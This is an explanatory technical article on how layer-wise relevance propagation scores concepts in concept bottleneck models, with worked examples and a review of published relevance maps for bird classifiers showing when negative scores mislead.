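# Layer-wise relevance propagation from class labels to concepts: how concepts are scored and when a negative score misleads

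## What is being explained when a class label is traced back to concepts?

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that works in two steps. Given a photograph of a bird, it first predicts a list of properties that people have names for, such as a yellow belly or a striped wing, and then computes the species from that list alone. These properties are called concepts, and the list is called the bottleneck because the photograph can affect the label only through it. A person who wants to know why the model chose one species over another can at least read the list. An ordinary image classifier goes from pixels to label through layers of unnamed numbers, which are hard to interpret.

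The list of predicted concepts doesn't show which ones mattered for the label, or in which direction. To find out, researchers use techniques first built to score pixels, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which gives each concept a positive or negative score for the predicted class. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) applied LRP to a set of bird classifiers. In some of them, the concepts predicted as present mostly received negative scores. A model could correctly identify a yellow-bellied bird and correctly predict its yellow belly, yet LRP could still give that concept a negative score. The possible meaning of such a score depends a good deal on how the model is built.

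### The two parts of the model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its current form. Versions from 2009 had already predicted named attributes first, but end-to-end networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed how to turn an end-to-end network into a bottleneck model by resizing one of its layers to have one neuron per concept and adding a training penalty when a neuron's output differs from the annotation for its concept.

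They write the result as f(g(x)). The function g is the concept encoder, which turns the image x into a vector of concept values, one number per concept. The function f is the label layer, which turns that vector into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. In their bird classifier g is a large image network called Inception-v3, while f is a single linear layer. For a class c, a linear layer computes

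$$s_c = b_c + \sum_i w_{ic}\, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the value of concept i, $w_{ic}$ is the learned weight from that concept to the class, and $b_c$ is a constant called the bias. According to *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026), almost all methods for building these models still combine concept scores linearly. There are exceptions, including models with two linear layers and a ReLU between them (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero), and for those a single weight per concept and class no longer describes the whole computation.

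Because f depends only on the list, a person can change an entry and recompute the label. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. In their motivating example, a radiologist wants to know whether a model would still predict severe arthritis if it had not detected a bone spur, so she changes that value and checks the new prediction.

### The birds and their annotations

Much of this research uses Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. It was still the standard visual benchmark for these models when Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. For each image, a single crowdworker, not a birding expert, filled in 312 yes-or-no attributes. The results were noisy, with some workers calling a species' belly red and others calling it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore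 took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow images were labeled as showing black wings, they gave every crow image that label. They then kept only the attributes that the vote had marked present in at least ten species, which left 112.

The vote replaces instance-level annotation, which describes one image, with class-level annotation, which describes a species and is identical for all its images. *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby's (2025) doctoral thesis at Cardiff University, gives the example of male and female mallards, which look different but share one concept vector, with white wings that fit only the male and brown upperparts that fit only the female. The class-level annotations also give a leg colour when the leg is hidden from the camera. Saralajew and colleagues found that the class-level labels agree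 with the original per-image annotations on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Agreement rises only to about 84% when counting just the annotations that the workers were surest of, so careless labelling explains little of the mismatch.

Class-level annotation gives every species a fixed code of 112 bits, so a network that recognises the species by any means can output the whole code correctly without using the pixels of the belly or the wing. Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers directly on the per-image annotations, without images, and the best of them got 37.5% of species right. The reported accuracy of widely used concept bottleneck models is above 70%. A model that relied only on the concepts visible in an image might exceed 37.5%, because the annotations are noisy and an image can show shades of a concept that a yes or no leaves out. But the gap is wide enough to suspect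 that a predicted "yellow belly" carries information about more than the colour of the belly.

Other datasets have instance-level concepts from the start. In the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues used, two knees with the same arthritis grade can have different concept annotations. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) built a synthetic dataset of playing cards for *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*. The concepts are the cards in view, and the class is the poker hand they make. With a full deck, many different triples of cards make a flush, so each image needs its own concept list.

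### What the label layer learns from, and what it receives

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, the encoder g learns to predict concepts from images, while the label layer f separately learns to predict species from the annotated concepts, which are exactly 0 or 1. On a new image, however, f receives g's predictions instead of clean annotations. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), for instance, these predictions are estimated probabilities. Sequential training removes this mismatch by training g first and then training f on g's actual predictions, including the mistakes.

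Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error, with λ chosen by the researcher. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier whose middle layer need not correspond to any concept. As λ grows, the result approaches sequential training. At intermediate values, the encoder can adjust how it represents the concepts to make the species easier to compute. This helped on CUB, where the joint model got the species wrong for 19.9% of images, compared with 24.0% for the independent model and 24.3% for the sequential one. A standard network without concept training got 17.5% wrong.

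The sign of a concept's score depends more on which number the designer passes to the label layer than on the training method. One option is the encoder's direct output for the concept, called a raw score or logit. It can be any number, with values above zero meaning predicted present and values below zero meaning predicted absent. The other option is the output of a sigmoid function, which converts the raw score to a value between 0 and 1, so that 4 becomes about 0.98 and −4 becomes about 0.02. With the sigmoid output, a concept that the model confidently predicts as absent has a value near zero and adds almost nothing to the sum. With the raw score, the same concept has a negative value and contributes as fully as a present one. This adds many terms to the sum when most concepts are absent, as in a sample image of an olive-sided flycatcher in Furby's thesis, where 21 of the 112 concepts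 are marked present and 91 are absent.

Koh and colleagues fed raw concept scores to the label predictor in their sequential and joint bird models. Adding a sigmoid in between raised the joint model's error from 19.9% to 22.4%, and they suspected that squeezing the scores makes the model harder to optimise. The sigmoid made interventions simpler, because a person can set a concept to 0 or 1. Raw scores have no natural values for "present" and "absent", so for the other models they used the 95th and 5th percentiles of the concept's raw scores in the training data.

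Furby's thesis covers both kinds of bird model. Each model uses a VGG-16 image network as its encoder and a single linear layer to predict the label.

| Training method | Label layer learns from | Label layer receives on a new image | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | annotations, 0 or 1 | sigmoid outputs | 77.51% | 96.85% |
| Sequential | raw scores | raw scores | 75.35% | 96.85% |
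| Sequential | sigmoid outputs | sigmoid outputs | 77.28% | 96.72% |
| Joint | raw scores | raw scores | 78.75% | 96.12% |
| Joint | sigmoid outputs | sigmoid outputs | 75.35% | 94.87% |

Readers cannot tell which models use raw scores from either the species accuracies or the printed concept values. In their 2023 paper, Furby and colleagues list concept values between 0 and 1 for all four models they tested, including the two whose label layers received raw scores. For those two, a listed value of 1.0 stands for some positive raw score. The label layer multiplied that raw score, which the table omits, by its weight.

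### From heatmaps to strips

An attribution method scores how much each input, such as a pixel, word or concept, contributed to a single prediction. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides up the classifier's output by passing it back layer by layer, so that the scores in every layer add up to that output. Gradient methods, the other large family, measure sensitivity, which is how the output would respond to a very small change in an input. An input can score high on one measure and low on the other, and *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) treats the two as complementary.

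A saliency map displays relevance scores as colours, usually red for positive and blue for negative. Laid over a photograph, it forms a heatmap, and viewers can see whether the red falls on the wing. To explain the encoder of a concept bottleneck model, one can trace the output for one concept back to the pixels and draw a heatmap of this kind. To explain the label layer, one traces the species score back only as far as the concept vector, which is not an image. Furby and colleagues draw the vector as a strip of 112 segments, one for each concept in index order, and colour each segment by its relevance.

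The strip looks like a heatmap, but a viewer has to read it differently. Neighbouring pixels in a heatmap often belong to the same feather, whereas segments are adjacent only because of how the concepts are numbered, so a cluster of red need not correspond to any part of the bird. The colour shows only a concept's relevance. To find out whether the model predicted a yellow belly, the viewer has to check a separate list of concept values. The viewer can then compare relevance with presence, which is impossible with pixels because a pixel is never present or absent. One expects the concepts that the model found in the bird to be red, so a blue segment for a present concept looks like a fault, though whether it is one depends on what blue means.

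### Three readings of a negative score

Published descriptions of negative relevance are imprecise on this point. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to images of tissue, negative values, shown in blue, "contradict" the class. In *What is relevant in a text document?* the sign shows whether a word contributes for or against a decision. In *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), where the classes are cell types, a negative value means that a unit of the network pushes the prediction down. Each of these descriptions can be read in at least three ways, and a concept can fit one reading but not another.

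The most literal reading of a concept's negative score, the score reading, is that the concept lowered the score of this class. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* describes how, in a linear model, an input contributes its value times its weight to a class's score. When that product is negative, the class's score is lower than it would be if the product were zero, whatever the scores of other classes.

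On the rival reading, a negative score means that the concept made the class less probable compared with the alternatives. Classifiers usually convert scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, whose result depends only on the differences between the scores. If a concept takes 0.2 off the Baltimore oriole's score and 0.5 off every other species' score, it raises the oriole's probability despite its negative contribution to the oriole's score. Checking for this requires the concept's contributions to the other classes, which a strip drawn for a single class leaves out. Yet this comparison between classes may well be what most viewers want to know about. Furby's thesis cites Miller's work on how people explain things to each other, which found that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened and not another.

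The evidence reading takes a negative score to mean that the concept is evidence against the class in the world, so that a bird with a yellow belly would be less likely to be a Baltimore oriole than a bird without one. That is a claim about birds rather than the model, and one could check it with a field guide. Koh and colleagues made this distinction early on, stating that they study changes to the predicted value of a concept inside the model, not changes to the concept in reality. In their example, knee swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. Inducing swelling would not give anyone arthritis, but a model can still use swelling to predict the arthritis grade, and correcting its predicted value for swelling can improve the label.

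The gap between model and world is wider with CUB, because a concept's value may not track the concept itself. Saralajew and colleagues describe a value for "curved beak" that instead tracks cues to the species elsewhere in the image. The label layer then learns to use that value as evidence about the species, so the sign of its contribution, whether positive or negative, is poor evidence about the beak.

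## How does relevance propagation score a concept?

When the label layer is a single linear layer, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the class score back to the concepts in one step, and anyone can check the result by hand.

Take an invented label layer with four concepts and no bias. For one photograph, the encoder outputs raw scores of 4 for yellow belly, 3 for striped wing, −5 for hooked bill and −8 for blue crown. It therefore predicts a yellow belly and a striped wing, and no hooked bill or blue crown. The weights from these concepts to one of the classes are 2, 1, −1 and 1.5, so the score of that class is

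$$4\times 2 + 3\times 1 + (-5)\times(-1) + (-8)\times 1.5 = 8 + 3 + 5 - 12 = 4$$

LRP has to divide this 4 among the four concepts.

### Starting relevance and conservation

The starting relevance is the amount assigned to the explained class before propagation begins. In *What is relevant in a text document?* it is the class's raw score, and every other class starts at zero, so the explanation covers only that class. Samek, Arras and colleagues (2022) also start from the score before the softmax in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. They add that propagation can start from another class instead, such as the true class when the model predicted the wrong one.

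Some software, such as the *LRP* implementation in Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, divides all the relevances by the class score so that they add up to 1. This is equivalent to starting with a relevance of 1, so in the example every concept's relevance would be a quarter of its value when starting from 4. Users have to multiply the relevances by the class score to compare them with the output of other programs. The signs stay the same as long as the class score is positive.

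Conservation, meaning that each layer's relevances add up to the starting relevance, is the core of LRP. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach and colleagues define the method as a set of constraints that many different algorithms could satisfy. They also show that a scheme can conserve relevance and still assign the wrong signs. Suppose we divide the score of 4 in proportion to the size of each term, ignoring its sign. The terms 8, 3, 5 and −12 have sizes that add up to 28, so the four concepts get 1.14, 0.43, 0.71 and 1.71, which add up to 4. But the blue crown, which lowered the class score by 12, gets the largest positive relevance. Bach and colleagues reject this scheme because it gives every input the same sign as the prediction, which is unrealistic for many classification problems. So if a program reports that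 relevance was conserved, the totals match, but the signs could still be wrong.

### The basic rule

The rule that Furby and colleagues used on the label layer of their bird classifiers is LRP-0, the simplest in the family. For an input i that feeds the outputs k of a layer, it is

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{z_k}\, R_k, \qquad z_k = b_k + \sum_h a_h w_{hk}$$

Here $R_k$ is the relevance already assigned to output k, and $z_k$ is the total the layer computed for that output, including its bias. The fraction is the share of the total that came from input i. If the input's term has the opposite sign to the total, the fraction is negative, and the relevance passed to input i has the opposite sign to $R_k$.

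Samek and colleagues give a reason for each factor in the numerator. They include the value $a_i$ because a strongly active neuron probably encodes something in the image, such as a rooster's comb, and should get more relevance than an inactive one. They include the weight $w_{ik}$ because something in the image can still be irrelevant to the task. Sensitivity analysis leaves out the value. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) points out that for a linear model, sensitivity analysis returns each weight's square or absolute size. With squared weights, the four concepts would score 4, 1, 1 and 2.25 on every photograph.

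Both arguments assume that inputs can't be negative. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a feature is intuitively relevant if it is present and the classifier reacts to it, meaning that its value and weight are both above zero. Samek and colleagues note that neurons with a ReLU have activations that are positive or zero, so an inactive neuron gets no relevance. But a raw concept score can be far below zero when the model is confident that the concept is absent, and the formula treats that score as a large input.

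### Value times weight

On a linear label layer only the explained class c carries any relevance, so the sum over k has one term. The total $z_c$ is the class score $s_c$. If the starting relevance is also $s_c$, the two cancel:

$$R_i = \frac{a_i w_{ic}}{s_c}\, s_c = a_i w_{ic}$$

A concept's relevance is its value times its weight, provided that the class score isn't exactly zero. Bach and colleagues remark that the linear case is nothing new, and Samek and colleagues give the same product as the natural explanation of any linear model. On a linear label layer, LRP therefore adds no information beyond these products, and a strip of 112 coloured segments made this way plots 112 of them.

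For the invented bird, the relevances are +8, +3, +5 and −12. The −12, the largest in magnitude, is for a blue crown, which the model predicted the bird doesn't have. The hooked bill, also predicted absent, has a higher relevance than the striped wing.

Now suppose the label layer receives 0 or 1 for each concept, with the same weights. The values become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the two absent concepts receive zero relevance.

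| Concept | Weight | Raw score | Relevance | Value as 0 or 1 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 2 | 4 | +8 | 1 | +2 |
| Striped wing | 1 | 3 | +3 | 1 | +1 |
| Hooked bill | −1 | −5 | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue crown | 1.5 | −8 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Class score | | | 4 | | 3 |

Actual sigmoid outputs would be close to these values. The raw scores 4, 3, −5 and −8 become about 0.98, 0.95, 0.007 and 0.0003, which gives relevances of about +1.96, +0.95, −0.007 and +0.0005. In practice, a designer who added a sigmoid would also retrain the label layer, which would change its weights. Holding the weights fixed isolates the effect of the choice of values. For the same bird, raw scores give a strip dominated by a large negative score, while sigmoid outputs give one with no visible negative score.

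### Four combinations of signs

The sign of a product depends on two signs, so there are four cases.

| Model's prediction for the concept | Weight to the class | Relevance with raw scores | Relevance with sigmoid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Present | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Absent | Positive | Negative | About zero |
| Absent | Negative | Positive | About zero |

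With raw scores, relevance can be negative either because the model found something that lowers the class score or because it failed to find something that would have raised it. The blue crown in the example is the second case. Its weight is +1.5, so finding a blue crown raises the class score, and its relevance is −12 because the model didn't find one. Someone who saw a deep blue segment labelled "blue crown" and didn't check the concept value could easily conclude that birds of this class don't have blue crowns, which is the opposite of what the weight implies.

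The positive scores have the same ambiguity. The hooked bill gets +5 because the model confidently predicts that it is absent and the weight is −1. A list of "the concepts that supported this label" would include the hooked bill, and a reader would have to know that the entry means "no hooked bill".

A sigmoid removes the ambiguity because its output is never negative. Under LRP-0, starting from the raw class score, a concept's relevance then always has the same sign as its weight, so a present concept with negative relevance must have a negative weight. The drawback is that an absent concept receives almost no relevance. The missing hooked bill adds almost nothing to the class score, although a hooked bill would have lowered it by a point.

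Whether an absent concept contributes about zero also depends on how close its sigmoid output is to zero. A concept with an output of 0.4 counts as absent under the usual threshold of 0.5, but with a weight of 5 it still adds 2 to the score. Small contributions also add up. The sample flycatcher in Furby's thesis has 91 concepts marked absent. If each had a sigmoid output of 0.02 and a weight of 1, together they would add 1.8, about as much as the yellow belly does in the example.

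### How the other rules treat negative terms

LRP-0 keeps positive and negative terms on an equal footing. Other rules don't, and the choice between them can remove a negative score altogether. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, explain how to choose a rule for each layer of a network, and later papers often follow their scheme. A programming tutorial from TU Berlin covers several of the rules with one formula:

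$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i\, \rho(w_{ik})}{\epsilon + \sum_h a_h\, \rho(w_{hk})}\, R_k$$

The sum in the denominator includes the bias as an extra input whose value is always 1. LRP-0 leaves the weights unchanged and sets ε to zero.

The epsilon rule also leaves the weights unchanged but adds a small ε to the denominator. Without ε, relevances can become huge when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. This can happen on a label layer too if the starting relevance is 1. With a class score of 0.04, a term of 8 would get a relevance of 200. Bach and colleagues add ε when the total is positive and subtract it when the total is negative, so the denominator always moves away from zero. The shorter formula in the tutorial moves it away from zero only when the total is positive. The ε absorbs some relevance, so conservation becomes approximate. On a single linear layer, the rule multiplies every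 concept's relevance by the same factor, so signs and rankings stay the same as long as ε moves the denominator away from zero.

The alpha-beta rule pools the positive terms and the negative terms separately and then weights the two pools:

$$R_i = \sum_k \left( \alpha\, \frac{(a_i w_{ik})^+}{\sum_h (a_h w_{hk})^+} - \beta\, \frac{(a_i w_{ik})^-}{\sum_h (a_h w_{hk})^-} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

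The superscript + keeps a number if it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise, and the superscript − does the same for negative numbers. Any bias goes into the pool that matches its sign. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation of another software package, lists α = 2 and β = 1 as defaults. The table applies these rules to the invented bird's raw scores, with a starting relevance of 4 and an ε of 1, exaggerated to make the loss visible.

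| Rule | Yellow belly | Striped wing | Hooked bill | Blue crown | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | +8 | +3 | +5 | −12 | 4 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | +6.4 | +2.4 | +4 | −9.6 | 3.2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | +4 | +1.5 | +2.5 | −4 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | +2 | +0.75 | +1.25 | 0 | 4 |

The −4 in the third row is less informative than it looks, because with β = 1 the negative terms together always receive minus the starting relevance, however weak they are. If the blue crown's weight were 0.001, its term would be only −0.008, but the class score would rise to about 16. As the only negative term, the blue crown would then receive a relevance of about −16. The sizes of positive and negative relevances are therefore not comparable under this rule.

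The sign convention for β also differs between sources. Bach and colleagues add the β term and require α + β = 1, so the setting written as 2 and 1 in Julia-XAI is 2 and −1 in their paper. As an illustration, they set both to one half. That setting gives the blue crown a relevance of +2, because its term and the pool are both negative, which makes their ratio positive. The sign of a relevance score therefore can't be safely interpreted without knowing the rule and convention used.

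With α = 1 and β = 0, a positive starting relevance can't produce a negative score. Samek and colleagues suggest trying this setting first for every hidden layer of an unfamiliar ReLU network, partly because it has no parameters to tune. Losing negative scores may be acceptable for pixels. But Furby found that using this rule throughout a network produced nearly the same heatmap for every class. For a photograph of people in canoes with a bridge behind them, the "canoe" and "suspension bridge" maps were the same. A mixture of rules separated the two, and the people in the canoes then counted against "suspension bridge". Furby and colleagues therefore used α = 1 and β = 0 only in the first seven convolutional layers of the bird encoder, the epsilon rule in the next six, and LRP-0 in the three linear layers at the top.

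Furby chose LRP-0 throughout the label part because that part has only one or two layers and LRP-0 propagates both positive and negative relevance. This fits the advice of Samek and colleagues, who reserve LRP-0 for simple functions, such as the very top of a network, because its results become noisy in deep networks.

The positive-weights rule looks like the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0, and the two are easily confused. It replaces negative weights with zero:

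$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}^+}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}^+}\, R_k$$

If no input is negative, each nonzero term has the same sign as its weight, so the two rules give identical results. With the values 1, 1, 0 and 0, both return +2, +1, 0 and 0. With raw scores, they can give different results. The alpha-beta rule keeps the hooked bill, whose negative score and negative weight multiply to a positive term, and drops the blue crown. The positive-weights rule drops the hooked bill because its weight is negative and keeps the blue crown's term of −12. In this example, that term makes the denominator negative, which reverses the signs of the shares. The gamma rule is a compromise that multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ and keeps the negative ones. As γ grows, it approaches the positive-weights rule.

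Samek and colleagues state that the gamma and alpha-beta rules assume positive inputs. LRP-0 and the epsilon rule also have a theoretical justification only for layers with positive inputs. That justification, deep Taylor decomposition, derives each rule by approximating a neuron with a straight line around a chosen reference point, and for these rules the reference point has positive components. It therefore doesn't cover a label layer that receives raw concept scores, which can be negative. This hardly matters for LRP-0 on a single linear layer, because the relevances are the terms of the sum and are arithmetically correct. It is a good reason not to use the other rules on such a layer.

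### Where the bias goes

Real label layers usually have a bias, which doesn't come from any concept, and programs handle it in different ways. Suppose the invented class has a bias of −2, which lowers its score from 4 to 2.

LRP-0 as defined above includes the bias in the denominator. The concepts keep their relevances of +8, +3, +5 and −12, which add up to 4, while the starting relevance is 2. The remaining −2 goes to the bias. In general, the concept relevances add up to $s_c - b_c$, so conservation holds only if the bias counts as an extra input.

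One can also spread the bias evenly over the inputs, as Bach and colleagues do in their linear example. *What is relevant in a text document?* does this with both the bias and an ε of 0.01. Each concept then receives −0.5, and the relevances become +7.5, +2.5, +4.5 and −12.5. They still add up to 2, but none of them is purely a value multiplied by a weight. Over 112 concepts, the amount per concept is small, but it can determine the colour of a segment when the product is near zero, as it is for absent concepts in a model with a sigmoid. If dozens of absent concepts share the same faint blue, the colour may reflect only a negative bias.

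If a program leaves the bias out of the denominator but still distributes the whole class score, it rescales every concept's relevance. In this example, it would halve the previous values to +4, +1.5, +2.5 and −6. Captum can return the difference between the sum of the relevances and the model's output, which helps detect relevance that has gone to a bias or an ε.

### The same product from other methods

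Several attribution methods that start from different ideas arrive at the same numbers on a linear layer.

Gradient times input multiplies each value by the slope of the output with respect to that value. The slope of $s_c$ with respect to $a_i$ is the weight $w_{ic}$, so the result is $a_i w_{ic}$.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, begins at a reference vector r, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and averages the slope along the way:

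$$IG_i = (a_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial a_i}\big(r + t(a-r)\big)\,dt = (a_i - r_i)\, w_{ic}$$

A linear layer has the same slope everywhere, so the integral equals the weight. With a reference of zero, the relevance is again value times weight. A different reference would change the relevance and possibly its sign.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are the concepts and the payoff is the class score. All concepts start at the reference value and are switched to their actual values one at a time. A concept's Shapley value is the change in the score when that concept is switched, averaged over every possible order. Four concepts have 24 possible orders, but on a linear layer there is no need to go through them because the order doesn't affect the change. Switching the yellow belly from 0 to 4 always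 adds 8 to the score, so its Shapley value is 8.

All of these leave out the bias because it is the same at the reference and at the actual input, so their sum is $s_c - b_c$, as with LRP-0. Setting a single concept to zero and recording the drop in the score gives the same product. If the blue crown goes from −8 to 0, the score rises from 4 to 16, which is a drop of −12.

If LRP, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on a linear label layer with a zero reference, that confirms only that the software does the multiplication correctly. It can't settle what a negative score means, because all three methods use the same zero reference.

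### Through a layer with a ReLU

The label part of Furby's playing-card and chest X-ray models has two linear layers with a ReLU between them. The concepts feed a row of hidden units, and the hidden units feed the classes. Let $v_{ij}$ be the weight from concept i to hidden unit j, and $u_{jc}$ the weight from that unit to class c. Without biases, the forward computation is

$$z_j = \sum_i a_i v_{ij}, \qquad h_j = \max(0, z_j), \qquad s_c = \sum_j h_j u_{jc}$$

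LRP-0 goes back in two steps. The upper layer is linear, so starting from $s_c$ each hidden unit gets its value times its weight, $R_j = h_j u_{jc}$. The ReLU needs no rule of its own. As Bach and colleagues point out, once the relevance of a unit is fixed, the way it divides among the unit's inputs doesn't depend on the activation function. The lower layer then divides each $R_j$ in proportion to the terms of $z_j$:

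$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i v_{ij}}{z_j}\, h_j u_{jc} = a_i \sum_{j:\, z_j > 0} v_{ij}\, u_{jc}$$

The second equality holds because a unit is either on, so $h_j = z_j$ and the two cancel, or off, so it has no relevance to pass down. The concept's value still multiplies something like a weight, but that weight is now a sum over the units that are on for this image, and which units are on depends partly on other concepts.

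For example, a small network could compute a class score from three of the earlier concepts. Unit A computes yellow belly plus twice striped wing, and unit B computes yellow belly plus hooked bill. Each unit has a ReLU. The class score is 2A − 3B, so B detects a combination that counts against the class. If yellow belly is 4, striped wing is 3 and hooked bill is −5, then A is 4 + 6 = 10. The sum for B is 4 − 5 = −1, so the ReLU sets B to 0, and the class score is 2 × 10 = 20.

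In the backward pass, A gets all 20 units of relevance and B gets 0. A's 20 is split in proportion to its inputs, which were 4 from the yellow belly and 6 from the striped wing, so the yellow belly gets 8 and the striped wing gets 12. The hooked bill feeds only B, so it gets 0.

A second bird differs only in having a hooked bill, so that concept's raw score is 1 instead of −5. Unit B becomes 4 + 1 = 5, and the class score falls to 20 − 15 = 5. Unit A still has a relevance of 20, with 8 going to the yellow belly and 12 to the striped wing. Unit B has a relevance of −15, with four fifths (−12) going to the yellow belly and the rest (−3) to the hooked bill.

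| Concept | First bird: value | Relevance | Second bird: value | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 4 | +8 | 4 | −4 |
| Striped wing | 3 | +12 | 3 | +12 |
| Hooked bill | −5 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Class score | | 20 | | 5 |

The yellow belly has the same value in both images, and the network's weights are the same, yet its relevance goes from +8 to −4. This can't happen in a linear label layer, where the table of weights is enough to tell which concepts can score negative for a class when present. With a ReLU between the concepts and the labels, the sign also depends on which hidden units were on.

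LRP-0 still equals gradient times input here, because the sum over active units is the slope. Integrated gradients with a zero reference gives the same score, because without biases each hidden unit stays either on or off along the whole line from zero to the actual input. If the hidden units have biases, a unit may switch on partway along the line, and integrated gradients can then give a different score.

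Shapley values differ from LRP scores even without biases. For the first bird they are 2 for the yellow belly, 12 for the striped wing and 6 for the hooked bill. In half of the possible orders, the yellow belly switches before the hooked bill. This turns B on and lowers the class score by 12 points until the hooked bill's −5 turns B off again. Averaging over all orders gives the hooked bill credit for turning B off, while LRP gives it zero because B ended up off. Both sets of numbers add up to 20, but LRP's zero hides how much the class score depends on the hooked bill. Raising only its value, from −5 to 1, turns the first bird into the second and lowers the score from 20 to 5.

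## What do published maps of the label layer show?

The evidence comes from two works by the same group: a 2023 paper that Furby and colleagues presented at a workshop of the AI conference AAAI, and Furby's 2025 thesis, which added a fifth bird model, playing cards and chest X-rays. In the thesis's literature review, Furby found no earlier work that traced a predicted label back to predicted concepts. Researchers had only traced concepts back to pixels. In those pixel maps, the relevance for a single bird concept, such as wing shape, usually spreads over the whole bird.

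In their 2023 paper, Furby and colleagues trained four bird models three times each and made the maps with the best version of each. They report using LRP-0 for the single linear label layer. All four models identify the species correctly more than 75% of the time, so every map comes from a model that learned the task. The independent and sequential models share an encoder, so their label layers receive the same concept predictions.

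An appendix lists every concept's predicted value and relevance for four photographs. Each photograph's relevances add up to about 1, so the starting relevance was in effect 1.

### One oriole, four label layers

All four models correctly classify one of the photographs as a Baltimore oriole. They also predict the same 24 concepts as present and the same 88 as absent, and differ only in the relevances. This table counts the signs of the relevances, where "zero" means zero to the four decimals printed.

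| Model | Label layer receives | 24 present concepts | 88 absent concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | sigmoid outputs | 24 positive | 88 zero |
| Joint | sigmoid outputs | 24 positive | 88 zero |
| Sequential | raw scores | 20 negative, 4 zero | 35 positive, 53 zero |
| Joint | raw scores | 22 negative, 2 zero | 36 positive, 52 zero |

Some individual values:

| Concept | Predicted | Independent, sigmoid | Joint, sigmoid | Sequential, raw | Joint, raw |
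|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | present | +0.0615 | +0.0655 | −0.1321 | −0.2795 |
| Striped wing | present | +0.0696 | +0.0594 | −0.1963 | −0.0890 |
| Multi-coloured tail | present | +0.0658 | +0.0691 | −0.1373 | −0.2308 |
| White on the wing | present | +0.0470 | +0.0517 | 0 | −0.0925 |
| Yellow back | absent | 0 | 0 | +0.1915 | +0.1558 |
| White back | absent | 0 | 0 | +0.1195 | +0.1338 |
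| Blue crown | absent | 0 | 0 | +0.1872 | 0 |

Taken at face value, the sequential model's strip suggests that the model chose "Baltimore oriole" because the bird has no brown forehead, yellow back or blue crown, and despite its striped wing and yellow belly. A birdwatcher would give nearly the opposite account, and the independent model's strip matches the birdwatcher's, although both label layers received predictions from the same encoder and gave the right species.

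The relevances are also larger in the models that use raw scores. In the sequential model, the positive relevances add up to about 3 and the negative ones to about −2, for a total of 1. The independent model has no negative relevances, so its 24 positive ones add up to 1.

In the sequential model, more than half of all the concepts have zero relevance, including four that the model predicted as present. These zeros are odd because, under LRP-0, a present concept can get exactly zero relevance only if its weight is zero, and training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero.

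The main text of both works differs from the appendix on this photograph. The main text lists the independent model's top three concepts as white upperparts, yellow primary colour and multi-coloured tail. In the appendix, the top three are yellow underparts, striped wing and multi-coloured tail. There, the model predicts that white upperparts and yellow primary colour are absent, and both have zero relevance. The appendix is probably more reliable, since its relevances add up correctly.

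### Three more birds and one exception

The other photographs show a medium-sized, duck-like bird, which all four models classify correctly, and a herring gull and a hooded merganser, which all four misclassify. Two of the models use raw scores, which makes eight maps including the oriole's, and seven of them show the reversed pattern. The sequential model mistakes the gull for a red-legged kittiwake. Its map gives −0.2048 to the bird's grey wing, predicted present with a value of 0.996, and +0.1538 to a yellow crown, predicted absent.

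The joint model's map of the merganser is the exception, because its relevance scores have the usual signs. All 22 concepts predicted as present have positive relevance, and the highest scores are for duck-like shape (+2.2956) and medium size (+1.1385). The absent concepts have negative or zero relevance, with black underparts at −0.5524. For the same photograph, the sequential model gives duck-like shape a relevance of −0.1687.

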